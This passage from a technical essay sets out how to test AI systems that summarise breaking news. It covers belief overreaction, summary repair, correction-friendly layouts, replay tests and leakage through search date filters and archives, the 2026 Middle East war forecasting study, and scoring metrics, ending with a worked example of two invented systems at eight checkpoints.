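They then used a property of rational belief. If you expect to be more convinced of something tomorrow, you should already be more convinced today, so you can't predict the direction in which your own view will move. It follows that, on average, beliefs should move only as much as they reduce uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p_t$ at each step, the excess movement is

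$$Z = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-p_{t-1})^2 - \left[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\right]$$

Suppose a system gives the drone a 50% chance when it first hears of an explosion, 90% at 15:00 and 10% at 17:00. Its movement, the sum of the squared changes, is 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80. Its uncertainty falls by 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, so the excess is 0.64. A careful reader who went from 50% to 65% and then to 9% would have an excess of about 0.17. Even perfect reasoning gives a positive excess when the evidence reverses, as it does here, and a negative one in other cases. Over many events the excess should average zero, and a positive average indicates overreaction.

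Akke and colleagues found that all five models overreacted in every search where the models' beliefs could be measured, whether or not the prompt told them which chemicals they were working with. The standard measures count noise in the estimates as changes in belief, which makes even a perfectly rational agent appear to overreact, so the researchers corrected this error first. Beliefs changed most after the first batch of results, and later revisions were better judged.

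EvolveCast tests whether models revise their forecasts of real events when they read later news. Measured against human forecasters, the models' revisions were inconsistent and often too cautious.

| | Logic conversations | Laboratory searches | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence | A fact that settles the question under stated rules | A few results out of a vast number of possible ones | News from after the training cutoff |
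| What the earlier belief rests on | Rules and answers already in the conversation | The model's background knowledge | An earlier forecast about a real event |
| Standard of comparison | The provably correct answer | How a rational believer behaves | Human forecasters |
| Result | Too little revision | Too much revision | Often too little revision |

Some of the disagreement comes from the standards used. A model can revise more slowly than people without being wrong, because people also overreact. But the strength of the evidence probably explains more. In card-draw experiments that Akke and colleagues cite, people revised too much on weak signals and too little on strong ones, and language models made at least the first of these errors. A fact that settles a question is the strongest possible evidence, so the only possible error is to revise too little. A handful of results from a huge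 field is weak evidence, and the models revised too much in response to it.

None of these studies tested models on breaking news, but if news works the same way, models would make both errors. A system would believe the resident too readily at 15:00, when the only evidence is one sound, and resist the fire chief at 17:00, when the evidence is much better. Analysts made the same errors in the same order after Benghazi. They accepted that there had been a protest based on press stories, then took nine days to act on the email from Tripoli.

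A different explanation is that models favour whatever is already written in their input. In the laboratory, the largest swing came when the first results entered the input and displaced background knowledge. Afterwards the models kept choosing experiments close to the ones already listed, and they explored more widely when the researchers removed the list. In the logic conversations, the model's own earlier answers were also in the input. A tester can easily check this explanation by running the system at 17:00 with and without its 15:00 summary. If it keeps the drone account only when the old summary is present, hiding that summary would be a better remedy than adding more evidence from the fire chief.

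### Rewriting or repairing

Hiding the old summary means writing each new one from scratch, which can change sentences that were already right and makes it hard for returning readers to see what is new. The alternative is to keep the old text and change only the outdated claims.

*Detect, Remask, Repair* (Zou, Horvitz and colleagues, 2026) introduces StreamSum, a test of the two approaches. Language models invented events based on real news articles. For each event, they planned how the story would change, for example through a revised death toll, a new suspect or a reversed outcome, and then wrote the series of updates and a correct final summary. Other models removed unrealistic or repetitive events. The researchers kept only events whose final summary had weak support in the early reports and strong support in the full set. The system being tested gets a draft based on the first half of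 the reports and must update it.

Their repair method works in three steps. A detector reads all the reports and scores each word of the draft by how likely it is to need changing. The system blanks out the highest-scoring words. A diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write from left to right, then fills the blanks. In the researchers' example, about battery fires in Australia, the repair changes 1,800 fires to 2,140 and three deaths to eight, and leaves most of the wording alone.

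Repair improved the outdated drafts substantially. The versions that fill all the blanks in one pass were the fastest, adding less than half a second. Rewriting the whole summary matched the reports best but kept less of the original text. On a second test built from everyday conversations, however, a slower form of repair matched the source best while keeping much of the draft.

StreamSum uses invented events, so we can know exactly which claims went stale. That is difficult with real news, but invented events are probably tidier. Every event in StreamSum also changes in some important way, so the test can't show how often a system would "correct" a first account that was right all along. StreamSum measures accuracy by whether the reports support the summary, which is a weaker test when the reports contradict one another. At 17:00, report 3 is still available and supports "twelve dead",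 so a checker that only looks for support in any report will pass that claim. The checker also needs the time of each report and a way to tell when one replaces another.

The Benghazi talking points show a risk of local editing that measuring how much text was preserved won't detect. The press office changed one word to protect an investigation, and the new word made a claim about the event. In the simpler depot example, changing "Drone strike kills twelve" to "Drone strike kills four" corrects the toll but still states the cause as fact.

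A builder can reasonably have the system correct figures, names and places in the existing text, and rewrite the whole summary when a new report bears on what happened or who did it. After a rewrite, the system should compare the new text with the old one claim by claim, so that it doesn't drop a well-supported fact by accident.

### Corrections that don't arrive

Even a good correction helps only if the system finds and uses it. Full Fact's August 2026 audit of chatbots found that several models still gave misinformation after Full Fact had published its own fact checks. Those checks were already online, so a lack of evidence can't explain all of these errors. The search may have missed the fact check, or the model may have retrieved it but relied on older pages.

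Fact checks are also the easiest corrections to use, because they repeat the false claim and explain what is wrong with it, so a search for the claim will often find the check. Most corrections during a crisis don't repeat or explain the error. The fire chief gives a toll of four and doesn't mention the earlier twelve, so a search for "twelve dead port explosion" may miss his statement. A system can compensate by searching again for the event itself before it repeats any figure more than an hour or so old.

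### A summary that can be corrected

The directive for American analysts requires daily crisis reports to note any change in their judgments. A public summary can do the same with a fixed layout, filled in here for the depot.

| Part | Version at 15:00 | Version at 17:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Newest report used | 14:50 | 16:50 |
| Established | A fuel depot in the port exploded at 14:00. | A fuel depot in the port exploded at 14:00. At least four people died and eight are in hospital, according to the fire chief. |
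| Reported | One resident says she heard a drone just before the blast. Other reports of a drone repeat hers. An unnamed hospital worker says twelve people died. | One resident says she heard a drone. The fire chief says welders were working beside the tank that burned first. |
| Disputed or unknown | The cause and the number of dead. | The cause. The defence ministry is treating the explosion as an attack but has given no grounds. The neighbouring government denies any part in it. Fire crews have found no drone parts but have not reached the centre of the site. |
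| Changed since the last version | First version. | The death toll is now four. The earlier figure of twelve came from the hospital worker, who may have counted the injured. |

The time stamp should give the time of the newest report the system has read, because the time it wrote the answer can mislead. A chatbot that answers at 17:00 from pages no newer than 15:20 should show 15:20, so that readers know it may have missed the fire chief's statement.

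"Established" needs a rule that doesn't depend on how confident the model is. The rule could be that somebody in a position to know has stated the claim and no current report contradicts it. The chief's crews can count the dead, so the toll qualifies, with "at least" because they haven't searched the whole site. A claim stays in this row even if there is a gap elsewhere in the story. Fu and colleagues' rules wrongly allowed such gaps to remove a claim.

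Every claim in one version must appear in the next version or in the list of changes, and a program can check that it does. Under this rule, the CIA's correct judgment of 12 September could not have disappeared from later reports. Analysts would have had to move it to the disputed row, where readers would have kept seeing the question of whether there had been a protest at all until the survivors answered it.

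The list of changes should state the old claim as well as the new one. People who saw "twelve dead" at 15:05 need to know that the writer has dropped that figure, or they may think "four" is a different count. If the system gives a probability, it should put the range in brackets after the probability word and give the reason for high or low confidence in a separate sentence.

The layout takes up space and requires the system to keep its earlier versions. A chatbot that starts fresh in each conversation can still list what has changed in the reporting from time-stamped reports alone, for example that earlier reports put the toll at twelve. To correct what it told a particular person, it has to store that answer and show the change when the person returns.

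## Building a test from a real event

A clear layout won't stop a system from filing a rumour under "Established". To find out whether it does, someone can run a replay test, which feeds a system the time-stamped reports of a past event in order and examines its account at each checkpoint. A checkpoint is a fixed moment at which the system must give its account using only what was available by then, such as 15:00 or 17:00 on the day of the depot explosion. A tester builds a replay test in six steps:

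1. Choose the events.
2. Freeze the reports, each with the time at which it became visible.
3. Set the checkpoints.
4. Record the source lineage, meaning which report derives from which, and note which claims later reports overturned.
5. Write standing questions, which stay the same at every checkpoint.
6. Make altered versions of the event, each of which changes one thing.

Much of the work is preventing leakage, which happens when the system sees information from after a checkpoint. A system that has already read that welders caused a fire will seem cautious about attributing it to a drone, and the tester will mistake its knowledge of the cause for good judgment.

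### Choosing events the model hasn't read about

| Source of events | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Real events from after the model's training | The rumours, copying and confusion are real | Newer models will have read about them, and the truth may still be unsettled |
| Declassified crises with names and details changed | Reviewers have traced many of the reports and established much of what happened | Models have read about these crises too and may recognise them |
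| Invented timelines, like StreamSum's | The tester knows the truth and the origin of every report | Invented events are probably tidier than real ones |

With a declassified crisis, the hardest work of building a test is already done, but models have read a great deal about events like Benghazi and the October war, and telling a model to forget an outcome doesn't work well. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The answers to 201 of them became known before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs, and the answers to the other 276 after the latest. The researchers told the models to use only what they would have known before 1 January 2023. A model that could do this would have scored about the same on both groups, but the models did much better on the questions whose answers they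 could have read. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall, and only 33% on politics and geopolitics, the subjects closest to crisis reporting.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the leakage. When the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, about 98% of the explanations mentioned nothing after the date. Asked whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated that such ceasefires happen perhaps 10–20% of the time, then answered 4%. It reasoned similarly about a ceasefire between Israel and Lebanon, whose outcome it couldn't have read, and answered 45%; that ceasefire did happen. Either answer alone could be an honest judgment, so only a comparison over many questions can expose this kind of leakage.

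Two checks make it unlikely that the later questions were simply harder. Li, Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Human forecasters scored about the same on both groups, 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. On questions about the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended that September, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek-V3.2, whose data ran roughly to the end of the year, scored 0.136. DeepSeek-V3.2 was no better than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs.

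These models are old now, and the study tested only instructions. Changing a crisis's names and details may hide it better, but a disguise thorough enough to hide the October war might also remove what made it hard to interpret, such as the departure of Soviet families. A tester should ask the model which historical event the reports resemble and discard the case if it answers correctly. A wrong answer is only weak evidence that the disguise worked, because the model's summary may still be biased toward the real outcome even if it can't identify the event.

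Real events from after the model's training seem the best choice for the main test. The official training cutoff is a poor guide to which events qualify. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When told that its cutoff was November, the model correctly gave 15 November as the date President Biden met Xi Jinping, though it may have guessed, since the visit had been under discussion in October. The model's release date is a firmer limit, as long as the company hasn't since added newer facts to the model's instructions in the product.

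The tester should also choose events by a rule fixed in advance, such as taking every explosion of disputed cause that one news agency reported in a given month. A test built from dramatic reversals will reward doubting every first report. Paleka and colleagues found a similar distortion in forecasting tests that researchers write from old news. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask unless it had happened.

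### Establishing what was visible at 15:00

Collecting the reports by searching now can bring in later information, even if the search engine is told to return only pages dated before the checkpoint. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested Google's date filter on 393 Metaculus questions. For 71% of them, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41% a page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%. These percentages are approximate because a language model judged the pages, and it agreed with human readers on only 76% of those they checked.

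Later information appeared in older sources in several ways. A missile database first published in 2017 listed launches up to 2023. The text of a 2016 article contained nothing later, but its sidebar linked to news of a launch in December 2023. A page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023. A timeline of American conflict with Iran revealed the answer to a question about whether there would be a war by 2024, because it ran to 2025 and included no war.

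Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, measured the same problem against search results saved at the time. Every two days from September 2026, they saved what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from betting markets such as Polymarket. Once the outcomes were known, they reran some of the queries for 60 questions, using the date filters that three of the services offer. Depending on the service, the filtered results all but stated the outcome for 43%, 60% or 92% of the questions. Only 36.8% of the saved pages had a date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than when the page was saved.

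The order of search results can also leak later knowledge, even when every page is old. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018, and the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began. A search today for articles from the first three hours of the depot event might rank the one about welders first.

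News archives avoid some of these problems, but they often can't show what readers could see at a particular hour. *CCFinance* (Gawronsky, 2026) rebuilt a collection of financial news from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The archive records when its crawler saved each page, which may be long after publication. Of about 3.7 million articles saved in 2017, 79% were already more than a week old. Gawronsky also compared the text at 26,897 addresses that the archive had saved more than once, and 23,779 of them had more than one version. Many of the changes may be trivial, but a page's printed date doesn't show whether they are. If a page is dated Monday and the crawler saved it on Thursday, the saved copy shows what readers could see on Thursday, which may differ from what was there on Monday.

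A tester should therefore treat the time a copy was saved as the time the report became visible. If the news site published its depot story at 14:25 but the only saved copy dates from 18:00, that copy may already include the fire chief's statement, so it can't go into the 15:00 collection. For old crises, this rule would leave some checkpoints nearly empty. It is better to start recording when an event breaks, saving the main pages and the results of a few fixed searches every fifteen minutes or so. For events that nobody recorded, Wikipedia is useful because it keeps every revision with its time.

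### The 2026 Middle East war at eleven moments

The closest existing design to a replay test of a crisis is in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, by Li, Li and Zhou (2026). They studied the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and finished writing on 18 March, while the war was still going on. They used news coverage and interviews with five people in the region to choose eleven moments between 27 February and 6 March, including Iran's first counterattack, Qatar's halt to energy production and the appointment of a new supreme leader.

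At each moment, the models received news articles published before it, newest first, up to a limit of 480,000 characters. The articles came from twelve international outlets. There were 158 at the first moment and 1,787 at the last, by which time the older ones no longer fitted. The researchers removed articles with the same title but left other repetition and contradictions in place, to imitate what a reader of the news would face.

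The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Qwen3.5-35B and Kimi K2.5. Each gave a probability for each of 42 checkable questions spread over the eleven moments, such as whether Iran might try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. At every moment, each model also answered five unscored standing questions about matters such as how and when the war would end.

The researchers scored each probability as 1 minus its distance from the outcome, so an answer of 80% scored 0.80 if the event happened and 0.20 if it didn't. Always answering 50% would score 0.50. The models averaged 0.72.

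| Theme | Average score |
|---|---|
| Economic shocks | 0.79 |
| Outbreak of the war | 0.74 |
| Spread to new countries and new kinds of target | 0.67 |
| Political signals and leadership | 0.67 |

The models did best on questions where one physical event leads to another, as when a halt in gas exports raises prices, and worse on questions that depended on what leaders would decide. They scored lowest (0.18) on whether Iran would withdraw from its commitments not to acquire nuclear weapons. The models mostly predicted that it would, but by 18 March it hadn't.

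On 27 February all five models put the chance of direct American strikes between 75% and 90%, but they predicted that the crisis would end quickly. GPT-5.4 rated a narrow nuclear agreement mediated by Oman as the most likely way out. In the first phase, up to Iran's counterattack, it predicted that the fighting would ease within one to four weeks, and Gemini forecast a decisive period of two to four weeks. As the war reached energy facilities and drew in nine countries, the models stopped predicting a quick end and began to write that exhaustion and economic damage, rather than diplomacy, would end the fighting. By 6 March they mostly forecast an unwritten pause in four to eight weeks and no lasting settlement for months or years.

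This looks like a healthy revision, but the study can't show whether it came soon enough, because the researchers didn't establish what a careful reader should have believed at each moment. The near-term dates also changed less. GPT-5.4's estimate for the first real easing only moved from 1–4 weeks to 2–4 weeks. The researchers summarised these forecasts by reading the answers, so there is no exact measure of how far each model moved.

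The design has other limits. It covers one war, and each model answered each question once, so chance may explain some of the differences between models. Since the war hadn't ended, "no" meant only "not by 18 March". The researchers also chose the news sources, and none of the outlets they name is from Iran or Israel. Khandoga and colleagues' work on Ukraine suggests that the choice of sources can bias forecasts.

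Some questions also contained news that the articles didn't. At the second moment, the articles stopped just before the Israeli and American strikes, but one question was whether Iran would retaliate "in response to the strikes". Kimi treated the strikes as something that might still happen.

Later news seems to have got into the articles as well. Answering that question for 28 February, Claude wrote that Iran had named Mojtaba Khamenei supreme leader after an Israeli strike killed his father. The study's timeline dates his appointment to 3 March, and Iran announced it on 9 March. Claude couldn't have learned this in training, so the most likely explanation is that a website updated one of the articles before the researchers saved it. The other four models received the same articles but didn't mention the appointment in their answers to this question, so a tester reading only those answers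 would have missed the problem.

Testers can catch such errors by splitting each answer into single claims and finding out when each became public. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) applies this method to the reasons models give for their forecasts. The method would have flagged Claude's sentence about the new leader, but it would miss a forecast based on leaked knowledge if the model gave no reasons for it.

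### Checkpoints, origins and questions

Li, Li and Zhou chose moments at turning points, which they could identify only afterwards. If something dramatic follows every moment tested, a system can do well by always predicting escalation. Checkpoints at fixed times, such as one hour, three hours, a day and a week after the first report, also include quiet periods. The tester can add a checkpoint just after any report that overturned a claim, because that is when stale claims show up.

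At each checkpoint the system can start afresh or keep its own earlier account. Both are worth testing, because keeping notes can help and hurt. In Tao and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.8 Flash's forecasts were steadier when it kept notes. But before a September decision by Norway's central bank, all four main models kept stressing softer inflation in their notes, and their forecasts of a rate rise drifted down, yet the bank raised rates. In *FutureSim*, Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026) had models forecast events as news from January to March 2026 arrived day by day. They also saw models treat their own earlier notes as established fact and make overconfident mistakes as a result.

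For the depot at 17:00, a claim-by-claim record of lineage would look like this.

| Claim | Who first observed it | Reports that carry it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| There was a drone | The resident, who heard it | 1, 2 and 3 | Open |
| It was an attack | Unknown | 4 | Open |
| Twelve people died | Unknown; an unnamed hospital worker gave the figure | 3 | Overturned at 16:50 |
| Four people died | The fire crews | 6 | Current |
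| Welders were beside the first tank to burn | Unknown; the fire chief reported it | 6 | Current |

The tester also needs an answer key for each checkpoint, stating what the reports supported by then. Somebody who hasn't read the later reports should write it, since Fischhoff's experiments showed how much knowing the outcome changes which facts seem to matter. The investigators' eventual findings go in a separate column, since an account can be well supported at 15:00 and still turn out wrong.

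Standing questions for the depot could be:

- What happened?
- How many people have died?
- What are the possible causes, and how likely is each?
- How many separate sources support each cause?
- What have the governments involved done, and why?

The last question is deliberately vague because asking "Why did the neighbouring government close its airspace?" at 15:00 would tell the system about something that did not happen until 15:55.

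The choice of questions can leak an answer more subtly. Paleka and colleagues imagine a tester in 2025 asking whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can be settled in 2025 only if she has already died. A model that knows the test contains only settled questions can work this out. Similarly, if a replay test includes only solved cases, a model can infer that "cause unknown" is never the final answer. Testers can prevent this by including some events whose cause nobody ever established.

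### Altered versions

A single replay shows whether an account was good but not why. To test for a particular failure, the tester changes one thing, runs the replay again, and compares the two accounts.

| Failure | Change to the depot reports | What a sound account does |
|---|---|---|
| Source circularity | Add five articles that repeat the resident's claim, with no new witness | Treats the drone as no likelier than before |
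| Premature closure | Remove the fire chief's statement, or delay it until 19:00 | Leaves the cause open at 17:00 and takes up the statement when it arrives |
| Mirror imaging or a borrowed viewpoint | Swap the two countries' names throughout | Moves the motives to the other country along with the facts |
| Dependence on order | Reverse the order of two reports | Gives the same account once both have arrived |
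| Stale claims | Insert a correction at 16:30, in which the resident says that what she heard was a generator | Stops using her claim and the two articles that rest on it |

Some of the added copies should use different wording, because Metales and colleagues found that rewritten articles persuaded some models more than identical ones did.

Swapping names is a fair test only if the names have no history attached. If the countries were real and one had often sent drones across the border, a model could reasonably suspect that country more because of its background knowledge. Invented names avoid this problem. If the tester uses real countries, the reports should include any relevant history, so that it is swapped along with the names.

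Reversing the order of two reports can also change their meaning. A ministry that still speaks of an attack after the fire chief has mentioned welders is making a stronger claim than one that spoke first. A cleaner test keeps every time stamp and reverses only the order in which the system reads the reports, so any change in its account comes from position alone. Changing the time stamps so that the fire chief speaks first is more realistic, but then someone has to work out the right answer again.

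Testers can change the ending of a real event to help detect leakage. Suppose investigators blamed welders, but in the altered version fire crews find drone parts. If the model still blames the welders, it may be drawing on news in its training data. Because a model can give different accounts of the same reports, testers need to run each version several times, and a difference between versions counts only if it is larger than the usual difference between runs of the same version.

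### A frozen archive or live search

Giving every system the same fixed set of reports, as Li, Li and Zhou did, makes the comparison fair and repeatable. But it tests only how a system reads, not how it searches, and most errors in Suzgun and colleagues' test on BBC news came from retrieval. Letting each system search the live web tests the whole product, but this test can be run only once, while the event is unfolding, and each system will find different pages. A search run later can return pages that reveal how the event turned out.

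A searchable archive offers a compromise. Goel and colleagues gave their agents 7.36 million saved news articles, blocked them from the web and let them open only folders dated up to the simulated date. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, combined an archive with live search. They ranked the archive's pages using only text from before the date, so a page's later fame couldn't raise its rank. For the live search, a language model checked about 300,000 pages and withheld 16% of them.

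The checks miss a few pages. Wang and colleagues had the model recheck 3,087 pages with more effort and found 14 it had wrongly let through, about 0.5%. If a system reads twenty such pages for one question, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is about 10%.

The page checker must not have access to the event's outcome. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) filters both the short summaries in search results and the full pages, since either can leak later information. But Wang and colleagues point out that this filter is given the question's answer, and that it once withheld a legitimate forecast of award nominations, published two days before the announcement, because the forecast matched the outcome. If a filter were told that welders had caused the depot fire, it might remove the fire chief's statement, which was public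 at 16:50 and is the best evidence in the case.

An archive is limited to what somebody saved. When Tao and colleagues compared their four search services on the same question at the same time, about four in five web addresses appeared in only one service's results. Switching the service also changed Gemini 3.8 Flash's Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the best and worst of the four main models on the same evidence. So a comparison of two chatbots that search for themselves may reflect differences between their search engines more than differences between their models.

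The main test for breaking news should probably use a searchable archive of results from several services, recorded while the event unfolds. A few live runs on new events would then show whether the systems rank in the same order outside the archive.

### Separating retrieval errors from writing errors

Once an archive exists, the tester can run each checkpoint under three conditions: no documents, the system's own search, or the correct documents supplied.

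| No documents | Own search | Documents supplied | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The search missed what the system needed |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The system had the reports and misused them |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The system works at this checkpoint |
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | The answer leaked, or anyone could have guessed it |

The run without documents is an easy check for leakage. Tao and colleagues used it on GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after their questions had settled. The model scored 0.266, slightly worse than always answering 50%, so there was no sign that it had learned the outcomes in training. The check can miss knowledge that surfaces only when the model is given a related document, which is one reason to change the ending as well.

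Tao and colleagues looked for the source of errors differently. They took the cases where models trailed the betting markets badly and had a language model that knew the outcome identify the fact that would have improved each forecast, then check whether the forecasting model had received it. By this count, missing information reduced accuracy nearly three times as much as misreading did. But knowing the outcome makes it easy to pick out the fact that mattered, which is Fischhoff's hindsight problem again. Supplying the missing documents and rerunning the forecasting model shows directly whether they would have helped.

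When the search does fail, the tester should check what the system did, because the model may have read too little. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5, the most accurate of their eight models when tested without tools, opened less than one page per question and gained little from searching. Models that read more pages generally gained more. The tester can use a log of queries and opened pages to tell whether the fire chief's statement was missing from the results or the system never opened it.

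A system can find every relevant report and still summarize them wrongly. Wang and colleagues also saw agents favour unofficial reports over newer official statements. At the depot, this would mean keeping the hospital worker's count of twelve dead despite having the fire chief's count of four. To test for this fairly, the tester should supply every first-hand report available by the checkpoint, including those that turned out wrong, because a system given only the fire chief's statement has no conflicting report to weigh it against. The tester should also leave the decisive report unmarked.

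## Scoring the test, with a worked example

A replay test produces one account for each combination of system, checkpoint and altered version. A single grade for all of them would hide which mistakes a system makes, so it's better to score each type of failure separately.

### One score for each failure

To score source circularity, the tester compares the probability that a system assigns to a claim before and after adding copies of a report. The target is no change in that probability.

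$$\text{copy effect} = p_{\text{with copies}} - p_{\text{without copies}}$$

To score premature closure, the tester looks at the checkpoints where, according to the answer key, the evidence can't yet show which explanation is right. The score is the share of those checkpoints where the account states one cause as fact.

$$\text{early closure} = \frac{\text{checkpoints at which the account states a cause too early}}{\text{checkpoints at which the evidence does not yet suffice}}$$

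To test for mirror imaging or a borrowed viewpoint, the tester asks the system how likely each motive is, swaps the two countries' names and asks again. Let $q(m)$ be the probability that the system gives to motive $m$ for the country that closed its airspace, and $q'(m)$ the probability after the swap. The score is 0 if the swap leaves the probabilities unchanged and 1 if the system gives entirely different motives.

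$$\text{motive shift} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_m |q(m) - q'(m)|$$

For a stale claim, the score is the number of checkpoints after the correction at which the account still gives the claim as current. For stated probabilities, it is the Brier score over $T$ checkpoints, where $p_t$ is the probability given at checkpoint $t$ and $o$ is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it wasn't:

$$B = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - o)^2$$

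One of the standing questions asks for probabilities directly. If a system answers only in words, the tester can use the midpoint of the official American range for each term, so "likely" (55–80%) becomes 67.5%.

A system can do well on all five failure scores and still be useless. If it always answers "no confirmed information" and gives every possible cause a 50% probability, it never copies, settles on an explanation too early, invents a motive or repeats a stale claim, and its Brier score on a yes-or-no question is a middling 0.25. So each failure score needs to be paired with a measure of whether the system reports correct facts promptly.

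| Failure | Failure score | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| Source circularity | Copy effect | Rise in probability when the tester adds a second, independent witness |
| Premature closure | Early closure | Share of checkpoints at which the account states the cause once the evidence suffices |
| Mirror imaging or borrowed viewpoint | Motive shift | Delay in reporting the reason an actor gave for its own conduct |
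| Stale claims | Checkpoints the old claim survives | Delay before the corrected fact appears |
| Badly stated probabilities | Brier score | Distance from the probability in the answer key |

### What earlier tests rewarded

The closest earlier work comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has research groups run their systems on the same material. Its Temporal Summarization track ran from 2013 to 2015 and covered 46 events. As Aslam, Diaz and colleagues explain in *TREC 2015 Temporal Summarization Track Overview*, assessors read every edit to the Wikipedia article about an event and extracted short facts, called nuggets, each with an importance grade and the time of the edit. Systems read a stream of time-stamped web pages and sent out sentences. The first sentence to match a nugget earned the nugget's importance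 multiplied by a discount for lateness:

$$L = 1 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{t_{\text{system}} - t_{\text{Wikipedia}}}{6\text{ hours}}\right)$$

A system that reports a nugget in the same minute as the Wikipedia edit gets 1. A report six hours late gets 0.5, one a day late gets about 0.16, and a very early one can get almost 2. Expected gain is a system's total gain divided by the number of sentences it sent, and comprehensiveness is the same total gain divided by the total importance of all the nuggets. The track's official score was the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

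Dividing by the number of sentences stopped systems from winning by sending everything. In 2014 the run with the best timing sent almost 66,000 sentences per event and came last. But *TREC 2014 Temporal Summarization Track Overview* (Aslam, Diaz and colleagues, 2015) concluded that the measures were much less sensitive to lateness than to the other two qualities. On the 2013 floods in eastern Australia, a run that began 86 hours after the start scored 0.099, higher than the 0.053 scored by a run that began after 3 hours.

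The bigger omission is that the 2014 track's formulas don't account for whether a sentence is true, although the track listed modelling the reliability of information among its aims. A false sentence lowers the score as much as an irrelevant one. If a Wikipedia editor had added "twelve dead" at 15:00, the figure could have become a nugget, and a system that repeated it would have gained credit and lost nothing by never withdrawing it. The formulas also ignore how sure a system was.

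CrisisFACTS, a later TREC track that summarized disasters for emergency staff, moved to daily summaries. Buntain, Horne and colleagues report in *CrisisFACTS 2023* that assessors that year labelled each fact useful (1 point), redundant (0.5), poor (0) or lagged (0), where "lagged" meant that an earlier day's summary had already covered it. Timing therefore mattered only by the day. In the depot example, a system that reported the fire chief's toll at 17:00 would score the same under this rule as one that waited until 23:00. There was no label for a false fact, and when two assessors disagreed, the fact kept the higher score. For the Beirut port explosion, one of the events, assessors marked 103 facts as useful on the busiest day.

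Another TREC task, on push notifications, used a measure that gave systems credit for sending nothing when there was nothing relevant to send. As a result, a system that never sent anything scored 0.2471 on the 2015 topics, according to *The Effects of Latency Penalties in Evaluating Push Notification Systems* (2016).

### Two invented systems at eight checkpoints

The numbers in this example are invented, and so are the systems, Swift and Wary. Four reports now follow the original six. At 18:10 the neighbouring government says it closed its airspace because of smoke. At 19:20 fire crews reach the centre of the site and find no drone parts. At 21:30 the port releases camera footage of flames beside the welders before the first tank burned. Six days later investigators name welding as the cause. According to the answer key, the evidence is sufficient from the sixth checkpoint onward, once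 the footage is out.

Each cell below gives the probability of a drone strike, followed by any cause and death toll the account states as fact.

| Checkpoint | Answer key: drone | Swift | Wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:30 | 65% | 80%; no cause; no toll | 50%; no cause; no toll |
| 2. 15:00 | 65% | 95%; drone; 12 dead | 50%; no cause; no toll |
| 3. 16:00 | 69% | 95%; drone; 12 dead | 50%; no cause; no toll |
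| 4. 17:00 | 20% | 80%; drone; 12 dead | 40%; no cause; no toll |
| 5. 20:00 | 10% | 10%; accident; 12 dead | 40%; no cause; no toll |
| 6. Next day, 08:00 | 2% | 2%; accident; 4 dead | 40%; no cause; 4 not yet given |
| 7. Next day, 14:00 | 2% | 2%; accident; 4 dead | 35%; no cause; 4 dead |
| 8. A week later | 1% | 1%; accident; 4 dead | 5%; accident; 4 dead |

Swift states a cause too early at four of the first five checkpoints, including 20:00, when the cause happens to be right. It also keeps the toll of twelve for two checkpoints after the fire chief corrects it. Wary makes neither mistake, but its caution makes it report some facts late. The next table gives the checkpoint at which each fact could first have appeared and the one at which it did.

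| Fact | Available from | Swift | Wary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fuel depot in the port exploded | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The neighbour denies involvement and has closed its airspace | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Four people have died | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Welders were beside the first tank to burn | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| The neighbour gives smoke as its reason | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Crews found no drone parts at the centre | 5 | 5 | 8 |

Wary is late with all six, by an average of 2.5 checkpoints, compared with 0.5 for Swift. It even reports the correct death toll later than Swift does. If the tester scored only stale claims, Wary would get a perfect score on the toll, although it gave no toll until the next afternoon. Checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so the tester should also report delays in hours. Wary's delay on the toll is about 21 hours.

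The tester also runs the altered versions. With five copies of the resident's claim added at 15:00, Swift goes from 95% to 99% and Wary from 50% to 55%. Wary does worse by simple subtraction, rising 5 points to Swift's 4, but Swift had almost no room to rise. Swift's odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1, a factor of 5.2, while Wary's rise by a factor of 1.2. The tester should report both forms of the score.

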